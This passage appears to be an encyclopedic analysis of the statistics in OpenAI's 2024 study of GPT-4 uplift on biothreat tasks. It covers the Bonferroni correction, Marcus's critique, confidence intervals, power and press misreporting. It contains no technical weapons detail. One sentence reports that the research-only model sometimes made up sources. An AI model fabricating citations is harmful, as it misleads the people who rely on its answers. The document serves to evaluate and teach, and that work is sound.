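The size of the increase on each task is harder to establish. OpenAI gives no average for any single task in its text. It refers readers to raw data in an appendix, but the "Data downloads" heading there has no files under it.

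Marcus argued that increases on all five tasks are significant even by a crude standard, because five tossed coins have only a 1 in 32 chance of all landing on tails. That would be right if the tasks were independent, but the same 50 experts did all five. If luck had put several unusually good researchers in the treatment group, they would have raised its average on every task. In the extreme case, where people who do well on one task do equally well on the others, five increases are no more surprising than one, which has a 1 in 2 probability by chance. The true probability is somewhere between 1 in 32 and 1 in 2, so the consistency is some evidence that GPT-4 helped, but weaker evidence than it appears.

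On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 matched experts who had only the internet. They did not necessarily match experts with GPT-4, whose scores had also risen.

Ideation seems to have been the easiest task, since OpenAI reports that very few people scored 9 or 10 on any other task. If many participants were already near the top of the scale on ideation, GPT-4 had less room to improve their answers, and a small gain would be weak evidence of how useful the model was.

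Marcus also pointed out that 1 of the 25 experts without GPT-4 scored at least 8 on formulation, compared with 4 of the 25 with it. He wrote that on one reading experts were four times more likely to succeed at this task with a language model. The counts are too small to support that ratio. If five of the 50 experts were going to score at least 8 whichever group they were in, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time. Formulation was also only one of the five tasks, and if Marcus chose it because it stood out, the ratio probably exaggerates the effect. The scores were also for written answers, so an 8 doesn't show that an expert would succeed at formulation in practice.

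### Longer answers and the completeness score

OpenAI had doubts about its completeness result. People with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, but that may not mean they had found more information. Language models produce long texts, whereas people searching the web don't always write down the details they find, even ones they think are important.

Suppose two more bakers, Dora and Emil, read the same bread recipe, which has ten useful details. Emil has only the internet, and he writes down the six details that seem worth mentioning. Dora has a chatbot write out the recipe and pastes all ten into her answer. Her answer is more complete, though they have seen the same information.

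This matters because OpenAI wanted to measure access to information. Emil could go back to the recipe whenever he needed the other four details, so the gap between the two answers overstates what the chatbot gave Dora. The chatbot could still have helped her, because a beginner who doesn't know which details matter may be better off with all ten in one place than with a web page and poor notes.

Leaving out obvious steps could also have lowered accuracy scores, although OpenAI raised this concern only about completeness. Under the rule about missing steps, one such omission could lower an expert's score by several points, and a model's long list would probably have included the step. The averages don't show how much of the uplift came from people writing more down. Students gained more on completeness than on accuracy, as one would expect if that was GPT-4's main effect, but experts gained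 slightly less on completeness. With groups of 25, neither difference is reliable evidence.

OpenAI said the question needed further investigation. It could have asked the control groups to copy out everything useful they found, or questioned participants afterwards about details missing from their answers. When OpenAI later compared experts' answers with those of its o1 model, it formatted the experts' answers to control for differences in style. This stops graders from favouring a tidy list, but it can't restore details that experts knew but didn't write down.

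### What people could find without GPT-4

OpenAI found, partly from participants' search histories, that dangerous material was easier to find online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism has nonetheless been rare, OpenAI inferred that the main obstacle is more likely to be something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or the skill to work in one. It added that this could change if physical technology became easier to access, for example through the spread of cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers.

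The inference is plausible, and Peppin and colleagues likewise describe access to knowledge as only one part of the chain that leads to harm. But the experiment didn't test it, and the participants' scores can't rule out other explanations. Bioterrorism could also be rare because very few people want to commit it, or because those who do choose simpler weapons.

The scores are in some tension with this finding. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks, though one might expect many experts to have written nearly perfect answers if full instructions were a quick search away. The strict scoring rule may partly explain this, or the half-hour or less that people typically spent on each task. It may also be much easier to find a relevant paper than to work out a complete and correct answer from it. In that case, information was still an obstacle for these participants, and one that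 a better model might remove.

*GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), a summary for the news site Semafor, compared OpenAI's remark with a Georgetown University study from December 2023. Anders wrote that the study had drawn the same conclusion, quoting its statement that biorisk is already possible without AI, "even for non-experts". OpenAI and the study agree that AI is not a precondition for the danger, but they agree less about expertise, which OpenAI thought was probably one of the main obstacles. Anders also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that some steps in making bioweapons require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it. OpenAI's five tasks can't rule that out, since other steps may depend on information that is much harder to find.

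### How the result was retold

OpenAI's summary is that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". The last four words refer to marks on written answers, but they are awkward and easy to misread. Silicon Republic reported a mild increase in the ability "to create accurate biological threats", as though accuracy were a property of the weapon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* quotes a different version, in which the uplift is in "information acquisition for biological threat creation". That describes the experiment better, but it isn't the wording on OpenAI's page. Walsh likewise thought the published sentence might overstate the results, because the experiment tested access to information and not the creation of a threat. Whether "at most" is justified depends on how large an effect the study could have missed.

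The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* is among the most faithful press reports. It gives the four gains in points, says that they were not statistically significant, includes OpenAI's doubt about completeness and notes that only the experts had the research-only model.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* reported an "8.8% increase" in accuracy for experts and a 2.5 per cent increase for students. Gizmodo evidently divided the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points by 10, the maximum score. Most readers will take an 8.8 per cent increase to mean 8.8 per cent more than the control group scored. That would be true only if the control group had already averaged 10, so at any lower average the percentage makes the gain look too small. From an average of 5, a gain of 0.88 points is an increase of about 18 per cent, and from an average of 3,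 about 29 per cent. Applying the percentage to "creating a bioweapon" also suggests a change in someone's chance of success, which OpenAI did not measure.

Several headlines turned the score difference into a probability, such as Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024). The study estimated how much GPT-4 improved people's answers, not how likely it was to help. If anything, the scores point the other way from that headline, since GPT-4 appears to have helped a little on nearly every task. Bloomberg and Anders similarly treated the difference as a measure of risk when they wrote of "at most" a slight risk. Risk depends on how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much harm they would do, none of which the scores measure.

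Anders's headline is closer to the data because it gets the direction and rough size of the effect right. The word "easier" is unfortunate, though, because participants rated the difficulty of every task, and those with GPT-4 did not find the tasks clearly easier.

Reporting that there was no effect was a more serious mistake. Quartz first told readers that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, then quoted OpenAI's view that the research-only model may increase experts' access to information. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reports all four gains correctly, but its headline calls GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", and its text concludes that the model provided no more information than a web search would. Walsh was careful about the study's limits but still wrote that OpenAI and RAND had both concluded that chatbots gave users no edge. One forum user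 wrote in a post's headline that the study found no effect, and added Marcus's objection after a commenter pointed it out.

All of these treat a non-significant difference as no difference, but OpenAI did not. In its discussion section, it gives reasons why its conclusion differed from RAND's, including the larger sample and the research-only model. That explanation would make no sense if both studies had found nothing. Peppin and colleagues more precisely list the result as "no statistically significant uplift", although they go on to describe the studies as measuring an increase in risk.

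VentureBeat misreported the results. It reported no significant improvement on any measure "except for a slight increase in accuracy for the student-level group", but the experts' accuracy gain was more than three times as large, and neither gain was significant after the correction. It also attributed to OpenAI a finding that GPT-4 often gave erroneous or misleading answers. OpenAI's write-up contains no such finding, though it does mention that the research-only model sometimes made up sources.

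News reports often confused who used which model. Gizmodo, Bloomberg and The Verge's *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* all implied that everyone with GPT-4 had the unrestricted version. Readers of those reports would take the students' 0.25-point gain as the most that GPT-4 could help someone with little training, but the students used a version that sometimes refused to answer.

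The Verge's article was unusual in mentioning a footnote in which OpenAI says that the difference in total accuracy would be statistically significant if it were the only thing tested. The article applied this to "all participants", but the footnote refers only to "this difference", without specifying whether that means the experts, the students or both.

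## Whether the correction for multiple comparisons was right

OpenAI compared the treatment and control groups with a separate one-sided t-test for each measure, on each task, in each cohort. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and found no significant differences. Critics objected to the correction because OpenAI also reported, in a footnote, a result that would have been significant without it.

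OpenAI repeated the comparisons with the Mann-Whitney U-test, which uses the order of the scores instead of their means. The test pairs every person in the treatment group with every person in the control group and counts how often the treatment-group member scored higher, with a tie counting as half. In the bridge quiz there are 16 such pairs, and the chatbot users get 13 of them. A few extreme scores can distort a mean but hardly affect the order, so this was a sensible check on the t-tests. The results were the same, so a few extreme scores probably didn't hide an effect. But we can't tell from this check whether the threshold was right, since OpenAI apparently applied the same correction both times.

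OpenAI also used Barnard's exact test, which suits counts in small groups, to compare how many people scored at least 8 on each task. In an appendix, it tried other cut-offs and tested the totals. It found nothing significant there either, and it doesn't say whether these extra tests counted towards the correction.

### What the correction does and what it costs

If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, without a correction for multiple comparisons, would produce an average of 2.5 false positives. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

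The Bonferroni correction works because the chance of at least one of several events can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances. If a researcher runs m tests, each with a threshold of 0.05/m, the chance of at least one false positive is at most m × 0.05/m, or 0.05. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* gives this proof and warns that the method has low power. The proof doesn't assume the tests are independent, so the guarantee holds however closely the measures are related.

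OpenAI doesn't state how many tests it corrected for. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, which gives a threshold of 0.001. There would have been 10 tests if it had corrected only for those of accuracy, and two if it had tested only total accuracy in each cohort. The table shows what a comparison between two groups of 25 would need to reach significance under each count. The last column gives the standardised effect size, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

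| Tests counted | Corrected threshold | Chance of any false positive without correction, if the tests are independent | Smallest observed standardised effect that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 40% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 92% | 0.92 |

OpenAI published none of these figures. The last column is calculated from the t-test formula, in which t equals the standardised effect size multiplied by √(25/2) (about 3.54). With groups of 25, a one-sided test at 0.05 requires a t of about 1.68, which corresponds to an effect size of 1.68/3.54, or about 0.47.

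Correcting for 50 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which nearly doubles the observed effect needed to pass. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, the treatment group would need a lead of about 0.95 points to pass at 0.05, and about 1.85 points to pass at 0.001. OpenAI could have kept the correction and recruited more people. The 0.95-point lead, an effect of about 0.47 standard deviations, would pass at 0.001 if each group had about 88 people, three and a half times as many as OpenAI had.

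The correction sacrifices more statistical power than necessary when the tests overlap. If all 50 tests always gave the same result, they would amount to one test, and a threshold of 0.001 would hold the chance of a false positive to 0.1 per cent when the researcher wanted 5 per cent. OpenAI's tests overlapped only partly. The experts and the students were different people, but within each cohort the same people did all five tasks, and an answer that listed more of the key steps probably also had more of the details.

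### What footnote C covers

According to footnote C, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. The p-value, which OpenAI doesn't give, was therefore below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold.

The footnote also doesn't specify the cohort, but the size of the gains narrows the possibilities. For the students' gain of 0.25 points to be significant at 0.05 when tested alone, the standard deviation of their average scores would have to be about half a point or less, which would make their scores remarkably similar on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts' gain of 0.88 would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points, and a single test of all 100 people would be significant with one of up to about 1.7. The footnote therefore almost certainly refers to the experts or to everyone together.

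Walsh applied the footnote's claim to the whole study, writing that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". But the footnote covers only total accuracy across five tasks, not completeness or accuracy on any single task.

Combining scores across tasks makes a test more sensitive, even without a correction. Suppose that scores on each task have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.3. Good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out, so a person's average over the five tasks has a standard deviation of 1.33 points. A gain of 0.88 points is then 0.44 standard deviations on a single task, which is less than the 0.47 needed for significance without a correction. On the average, the same gain is 0.66 standard deviations, well above 0.47. So OpenAI might have found no significant difference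 on any single task even at a threshold of 0.05. Checking this would require the uncorrected p-values.

### Marcus's argument against the correction

In an essay written soon after the study came out, Marcus argued that OpenAI had analysed its data wrongly and so understated the risk. He wrote that researchers use the Bonferroni correction to guard against "fishing expeditions", in which someone tries a huge number of comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports the one that happens to stand out. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question before it started, whether using a language model makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test, which requires no correction. Marcus called the error the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives a significant result, and guessed that OpenAI had made it through inexperience.

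OpenAI's headline finding is about accuracy. A correction for 50 tests makes that finding harder to establish because OpenAI also measured originality, even though the originality of students' answers on the release task has no bearing on whether experts became more accurate.

Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. He wrote that the correction makes sense for many uncorrelated tests, and OpenAI's tests were surely correlated. But correlation only makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than it needs to be. That is a reason to use a less strict correction, and it would justify using none only if all the tests were nearly the same test.

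His coin-tossing argument, which gave five increases out of five a 1 in 32 chance of happening by luck, is weaker because the same experts did every task. Suppose the gap on each task is due entirely to luck, and equals luck particular to that task minus luck shared by all five, with both kinds varying equally. (This is the case if a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5.) GPT-4 then comes out ahead on all five tasks only when the shared luck is smaller than each of the five task-specific amounts, which has a 1 in 6 chance.

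His friend's count of nine increases in ten comparisons weakens in the same way. If the comparisons were independent, at least nine of the ten would favour GPT-4 by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Under the assumption of shared luck, every number of increases from none to five is equally likely in each of the two cohorts. At least nine comparisons then favour GPT-4 in 3 cases out of 36, or about 8 per cent, so the count alone wouldn't pass the usual 5 per cent threshold.

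The friend also proposed an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares groups after adjusting for a background characteristic, such as how often people already used chatbots. The friend expected it would almost certainly show a "massively significant" effect on a weighted sum of the outcomes. Nobody can infer that from the number of increases, since small and large gains count the same. Choosing the weights after seeing the results would also be another way of selecting a favourable analysis.

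*Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* shows that an analysis of variance with three factors involves multiple comparisons of its own, because it tests seven effects, one for each factor and four for their combinations. The three factors in OpenAI's data are access to GPT-4, cohort and task. An analyst who ran the full model and reported whichever effects were significant would have up to about a 30 per cent chance of a false positive. The remedy is to state beforehand which effect matters, which is also necessary for a plain t-test on total accuracy.

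Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor the test it used. He was wrong about the test, since OpenAI names the one-sided t-test and the Mann-Whitney test in its appendix and Barnard's test in the main text. But OpenAI does omit the most important p-value, the one for the difference in mean accuracy, although the appendix has a table of p-values for the number of high scores.

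### What can be said for the correction

Marcus's argument holds only if OpenAI meant to rely on a single test, the one for total accuracy. That is plausible, but OpenAI's write-up doesn't mention a preregistration or name a primary outcome, which is the one measure chosen before seeing the data to decide the study's question. OpenAI introduces the study as an assessment of uplift on five measures across five stages, and gives each measure its own heading and question.

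Correcting for all 50 results makes sense if OpenAI would have treated any of them as evidence that GPT-4 helps, because the chance of a false positive then depends on all 50. No correction was needed if only total accuracy could have counted. If accuracy had not changed but experts with GPT-4 had finished the acquisition task much faster, with a p-value of 0.01, OpenAI would probably have reported this as a sign that the model helps. But OpenAI didn't publish a rule for which results would count, so we can't prove whether the correction was right.

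Choosing total accuracy after the results were published is itself a selection. A critic looking for one natural test could have chosen total accuracy or total completeness, for the experts, the students or both groups together, which makes six possible tests. If GPT-4 had no effect, the chance that at least one of the six would be significant at the 0.05 level could be as high as 30 per cent, though it would be lower in practice because the tests overlap. Marcus chose the most obvious of them, and might well have chosen it before seeing any data. But he wrote after OpenAI had reported, in footnote C, that this test gave a significant result.

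OpenAI's one-sided tests were also lenient. A two-sided test at 0.05 allows only 0.025 for a result in GPT-4's favour, the same as the Bonferroni threshold for one test in each cohort. Either would raise the observed effect needed for significance from 0.47 to 0.57. The result in footnote C would fail under both of these ordinary choices if its p-value was 0.04 and pass under both if it was 0.01, so publishing the p-value could have settled much of the argument about the correction.

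OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Marcus publicly. Walsh summarised the dispute about six weeks after the study appeared, and mentions the criticism but no reply. But OpenAI had already expressed doubts about the standard it was applying in the original write-up.

On balance, correcting for all 50 tests was a poor way to answer the question in OpenAI's headline, because most of those tests were about other questions. The uncorrected result isn't fully trustworthy either, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI chose that test in advance.

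### The wider dispute among statisticians

Marcus quoted a "recent review" as advising that the correction should not be applied "routinely". He apparently meant *When to use the Bonferroni correction* (Armstrong, 2014), a survey of the correction's use in eye research. Armstrong does advise against routine use, but recommends considering the correction when researchers want a single test of whether all the null hypotheses are true together, when avoiding a false positive is imperative, or when they run many tests without hypotheses planned beforehand. The second of these is close to the opposite of OpenAI's position, but OpenAI did run many tests and published no plan, so the review supports Marcus less than the word "routinely" suggests.

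Other writers reject adjustment altogether. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, objected to its premise that chance should be the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argued that science assumes nature follows regular laws, so researchers should expect real associations, and that adjustment makes them miss these associations. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

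Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, also objected that the correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. If OpenAI had not measured innovation, time or difficulty, it would have had 20 tests, and the threshold would have been 0.0025 instead of 0.001. An expert accuracy result with a p-value of 0.002 would then have been significant, even with the same answers and marks. Perneger preferred that researchers describe which tests they ran and why, and leave the p-values uncorrected.

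Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies to Rothman and Perneger. Perneger had claimed that the correction tests only the general hypothesis that nothing differs, which hardly anyone cares about. Frane calls this a mistake, because a result that passes the corrected threshold supports a conclusion about that particular comparison. Rothman thinks real associations are common, but Frane answers that small samples still produce misleading ones. Two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the chance of a false positive, even if every other effect in the study is real.

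Frane is also unpersuaded by the complaint that strict corrections miss real effects. Any looser threshold would catch more of them, so that can't by itself justify a particular threshold. Frane recommends a larger sample or, if researchers can't get one, holding back from firm conclusions until a larger study confirms the trend. OpenAI's security concerns made this advice harder to follow. But Frane points out that a non-significant result doesn't establish the null hypothesis, so such a result under a strict correction need not have reassured the public.

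Frane finds no scientific basis for a common defence of Marcus's position, the claim that tests planned in advance need no adjustment. Many textbooks teach this rule, but 50 planned tests can produce false positives as easily as 50 unplanned ones. Planning does help when it singles out one test as the main one. Frane doubts that any competent statistician would adjust the main confirmatory test for a set of descriptive follow-ups, and Frane and Marcus agree on this. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome and treated the other comparisons as descriptive, even a firm defender of adjustment would have left that result uncorrected.

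Published advice on when to adjust for multiple comparisons still conflicts. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 publications, of which 5 oppose adjustment, 2 favour it and 11 make it depend on the circumstances. It proposes a single rule, that researchers should adjust if and only if they emphasise some results more because their p-values are small. Under this rule, a company that tests three doses of a drug and then markets the one with a significant result has to adjust for three tests, even if it insists that each dose was a separate question.

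The rule can also reduce the number of tests that need correction. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an animal experiment with 96 possible comparisons, many of which involve an established treatment or would be implausible on their own. Only eight could become the headline finding if they were significant, so the researchers need to adjust only for those eight.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. It reported all five measures, including the three that showed nothing, which counts against a correction, but it put accuracy in the headline. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule requires no adjustment if accuracy was always the main question, but does require one if OpenAI chose accuracy because it showed the clearest gain. The rule also requires an adjustment when readers single out total accuracy because they know it was significant. Hoffmann and colleagues admit that researchers who follow their rule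 can still deceive themselves about what they intended, unless they preregistered the study. They suggest publishing adjusted and unadjusted p-values side by side, which would have let readers of OpenAI's study apply whichever correction they thought right.

### Other ways to handle many tests

Holm's method, a common replacement for the Bonferroni correction, would not have made any of OpenAI's differences significant. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never produces fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, and none of OpenAI's differences passed it, so Holm's method would have stopped there.

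Controlling the false discovery rate might have made a difference. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of getting any. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/50. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Suppose OpenAI's smallest p-value was 0.002 and ten of the 50 were at or below 0.01. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.001, so none of the ten would be significant. They would all be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because the threshold for the tenth is 10 × 0.05/50, or 0.01.

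That would suit a study meant to find the tasks on which a model most needs further testing, where a few false leads are tolerable. It suits OpenAI's main question less well, because readers can't tell whether GPT-4 improves accuracy overall from a list of ten significant comparisons, some of them probably false. Frane accepts the method in some settings but not as a general substitute for limiting the chance of any false positive.

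OpenAI could also have corrected for multiple tests in a way that allowed for the correlation between measures. A computer can randomly reassign people to the treatment and control groups thousands of times, keeping each person's scores together, and record the smallest p-value each time. The threshold is then the value that only 5 per cent of those p-values fall below. This extends the method used in the bridge quiz, which counted 70 possible draws, and it would have been less strict than Bonferroni to the extent that the measures were correlated. Whether the accuracy result counted as significant would still have depended on the innovation scores.

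A single statistical model of all five tasks deals with the overlap more directly. For one cohort, the model would be:

accuracy score = average for the task + uplift × access to GPT-4 + the person's general ability + remaining variation

Access is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for people in the control group. The model estimates one uplift from all the answers, so there is one main test instead of five. The 50 experts produced about 250 answers, and the term for each person is essential because a talented expert's five answers are not independent evidence. If a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, treating the answers as independent would raise the chance of a false positive from 5 to about 17 per cent.

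When everyone completes every task, as nearly everyone did here, the test of average uplift in this model is the same as a t-test on each person's total, which is essentially the test in footnote C. Unlike the t-test, the model can be extended to test whether GPT-4 helped more on some tasks than on others, and it can pull extreme estimates from single tasks towards the average when there is little data behind them. Researchers would still need to choose the main test in advance.

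Choosing a primary outcome therefore fits this experiment best. MPOG (2025), a research consortium in anaesthesia, suggests that researchers with several outcomes may want to select one, or use a global measure that combines them, rather than adjust their p-values. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, written for a dental journal, likewise advises researchers to specify only one primary outcome in a trial's protocol. Total accuracy is a single, global outcome. It matches OpenAI's headline question and pools five small, noisy comparisons, which matters a great deal with 25 people in a group.

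With two cohorts, there would still be two tests. OpenAI could have used a threshold of 0.025 for each. Or it could have committed to testing the experts first at 0.05, and the students at 0.05 only if the experts' result was significant. This order keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent without lowering either threshold, but it means ignoring the students if the experts' result is not significant. The experts are the natural choice to go first because they had the research-only GPT-4, and OpenAI wanted to know the most that the model could contribute. It could then have reported completeness, time and the individual tasks as descriptive results, with unadjusted p-values.

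*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) still used the Bonferroni correction, in a much larger trial. It also required a minimum effect size and fixed its criteria beforehand. It is too late to fix criteria beforehand for the 2024 data. Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, without a correction. Frane's advice for a small study with a suggestive trend leads to the same experiment.

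## How large the effect was and what the study could have missed

OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" is a claim about the upper limit of how much GPT-4 helped. The average gains can't establish that limit, because the true uplift could be higher or lower than the one OpenAI measured, and the lack of a significant result can't establish it either.

OpenAI measured a 0.88-point gain in accuracy for experts using GPT-4. This result is as consistent with a true gain of 1.76 points, twice the measured gain, as it is with no gain, because both differ from the measurement by 0.88 points.

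Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, estimates that around half of papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarised OpenAI's finding as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift", which makes it sound as though the lack of significance rules out a larger effect.

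### A confidence interval for the experts' gain

An upper limit has to come from a confidence interval. For two groups of 25, the 95 per cent interval is:

measured gain ± 2.01 × standard deviation × √(2/25)

The figure 2.01 comes from the t-distribution for groups of this size. OpenAI doesn't give the standard deviation of the experts' average scores in its text. Footnote C is about significance without the correction. If it refers to the experts, the standard deviation was at most about 1.86. If the corrected threshold was 0.001, the standard deviation was also at least about 0.95.

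With a standard deviation of 1.86, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. With 0.95, it runs from about 0.3 to 1.4. The upper limit for the experts is therefore somewhere between 1.4 and 1.9 points, and it hardly changes if the footnote refers to all 100 participants and scores varied equally in both cohorts. (The first interval includes zero, although the gain would just pass an uncorrected test, because OpenAI's tests were one-sided and this interval is two-sided.)

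A gain of 1.4 to 1.9 points per task adds up to 7 to 9.5 points out of 50 over five tasks. An expert who would have averaged 4 without GPT-4 would average between 5.4 and 5.9 with it. That gain is well above the 0.88 points that most readers would take as the maximum, though some people might still call it mild. For the students, the same range of standard deviations gives an upper limit between 0.8 and 1.3 points, so "at most a mild uplift" fits them better, but they had the version of GPT-4 that sometimes refused.

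These intervals account only for chance, such as who ended up in which group, and not for the participants who ignored GPT-4, the tools it lacked or possible faults in the accuracy scale. The most GPT-4 could have contributed might therefore be higher than the upper limit.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in their laboratory trial and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval of this kind has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right.) They concluded that an effect above about 2.6 times was unlikely. This upper limit is a number, unlike "at most a mild uplift", so readers can argue about whether it is alarmingly high or whether the statistical model is sound.

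Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two specific hypotheses fit the same data. With a standard deviation of 1.86, the experts' result is about four times as probable if the true uplift is one point as if it is zero. Halsey cites a proposal that a ratio of 8 counts as moderately strong evidence, so a ratio of about 4 would be weak evidence that GPT-4 helped. With a standard deviation of 0.95, the ratio would be over 100. The missing standard deviation therefore matters a good deal when judging the evidence that GPT-4 helped the experts at all, but much less when judging whether the uplift could have been well above 0.88 points.

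### What groups of 25 could detect

OpenAI wrote that having 100 participants allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". The table uses a power calculation to show how large. It gives the true effect that a comparison between two groups of 25 would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, a common target in study planning. The last two columns convert that effect into points on the accuracy scale.

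| Threshold | True standardised effect needed | In points, if the standard deviation is 0.95 | In points, if it is 1.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.025 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 1.17 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

These figures are higher than the smallest observed effects that would pass each threshold (0.47 at 0.05 and 0.92 at 0.001), because chance can make the observed effect smaller than the true one. If the true effect were exactly 0.47, about half of such studies would miss it at the 0.05 threshold.

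By psychologist Jacob Cohen's common rule of thumb, a standardised effect of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. OpenAI's phrase "very large" is therefore accurate for a significance threshold of 0.001. A study of this size would detect a medium effect less than one time in ten at that threshold, and only slightly more than half the time without a correction.

An effect was even harder to detect on individual tasks, because a score on one task is noisier than an average of five. If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 2 points, GPT-4 would have had to raise the mean score by about 2.3 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect at the 0.001 level.

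In OpenAI's study, experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, a gain that was not significant after the correction. Even if GPT-4 really does raise accuracy by that much, and the standard deviation is 1.86, the study had only about a 6 per cent chance of finding a difference significant at the 0.001 level.

Marcus and Walsh both pointed out that the same differences could be statistically significant in a larger sample, and Marcus doubted that there would then be "any question about significance at all". That is true only if the gain stays about the same as more people take part, and a gain that is partly due to luck would shrink.

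OpenAI planned to use its data to decide how many people later versions of the study would need. If the true gain is 0.88 points and the standard deviation is 1.86, a study would need about 56 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at a significance threshold of 0.05, or about 140 at 0.001. Such calculations depend heavily on guesses about how participants will perform. Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of their control group would complete the main sequence of tasks, but fewer than 7 per cent did. They later calculated that, with so few successes, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

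Several underpowered studies that all find no significant effect can be mistaken for strong evidence that there is no effect. *Replication of null results* describes a cancer experiment and its replication. Neither result was statistically significant, so by one common standard the replication succeeded. But both experiments had large estimated effects and very few samples, so the results seem inconclusive. The same caution applies to citing the OpenAI and RAND studies together as two findings of no uplift.

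### Counting the high scores

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task, to see whether the gain was "actually meaningful in practice", which an average can't show. An average gain of 0.88 points on a task adds up to 22 points across a group of 25. This could be 22 people who each improve from 3 to 4, or four people who improve from 4 to 9 and a fifth who gains 2 points. Only the second case increases the risk if an answer must be nearly complete to be dangerous.

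OpenAI used Barnard's exact test to compare how many people scored at least 8 with and without GPT-4. For any given rate of such scores, the test calculates how often two groups of 25 would differ by at least as much as the real groups did if both had that rate. Because the true rate is unknown, the test repeats this for every possible rate and uses the largest probability as the p-value. On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

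In an appendix, OpenAI repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 7, 9 and 10. It also counted the tasks on which each person reached the cut-off, from 0 to 5, and compared the groups' totals with a t-test and a Mann-Whitney test. The results at 7 and 8 were similar, so the finding didn't depend on choosing exactly 8. At both cut-offs, experts with GPT-4 did better, but not significantly. OpenAI calls the effect sizes for the totals "moderately large", even though in its headline it describes the same experts' gain in accuracy as "mild".

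Too few people scored 9 or 10 outside the ideation task for those cut-offs to be useful, so the study has little data on the scores that would be most worrying.

A cut-off also discards most of what the graders recorded. With the cut-off at 8, an answer that improves from 2 to 7 counts as no change, while one that improves from 7 to 8 counts as a new success. Marcus objected to this loss of information and called the choice of 8 arbitrary.

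Counting how many people reach a cut-off score is less informative than comparing average scores. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 raises everyone's score by the same small amount and 10 per cent of people reach the cut-off, then counting high scores in groups of 25 is about as informative as comparing averages in groups of 9. OpenAI's sample was already too small to detect a medium effect in the averages, so the lack of significance in the counts adds very little reassurance.

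Hong and colleagues found a similar problem with pass/fail results. Slightly fewer people completed the main sequence with language models than without them, yet the group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers argued that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. The pass rates OpenAI later published for GPT-4o have the same weakness, and OpenAI showed them only in a chart, without discussing their size or uncertainty in the text.

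Average scores and counts of high scorers are both worth reporting. The average is better for detecting whether GPT-4 helps at all, while the count is more relevant if there is a real obstacle near the top of the scale. But a count needs many more participants before a non-significant result is good evidence against an effect.

### "Four times more likely"

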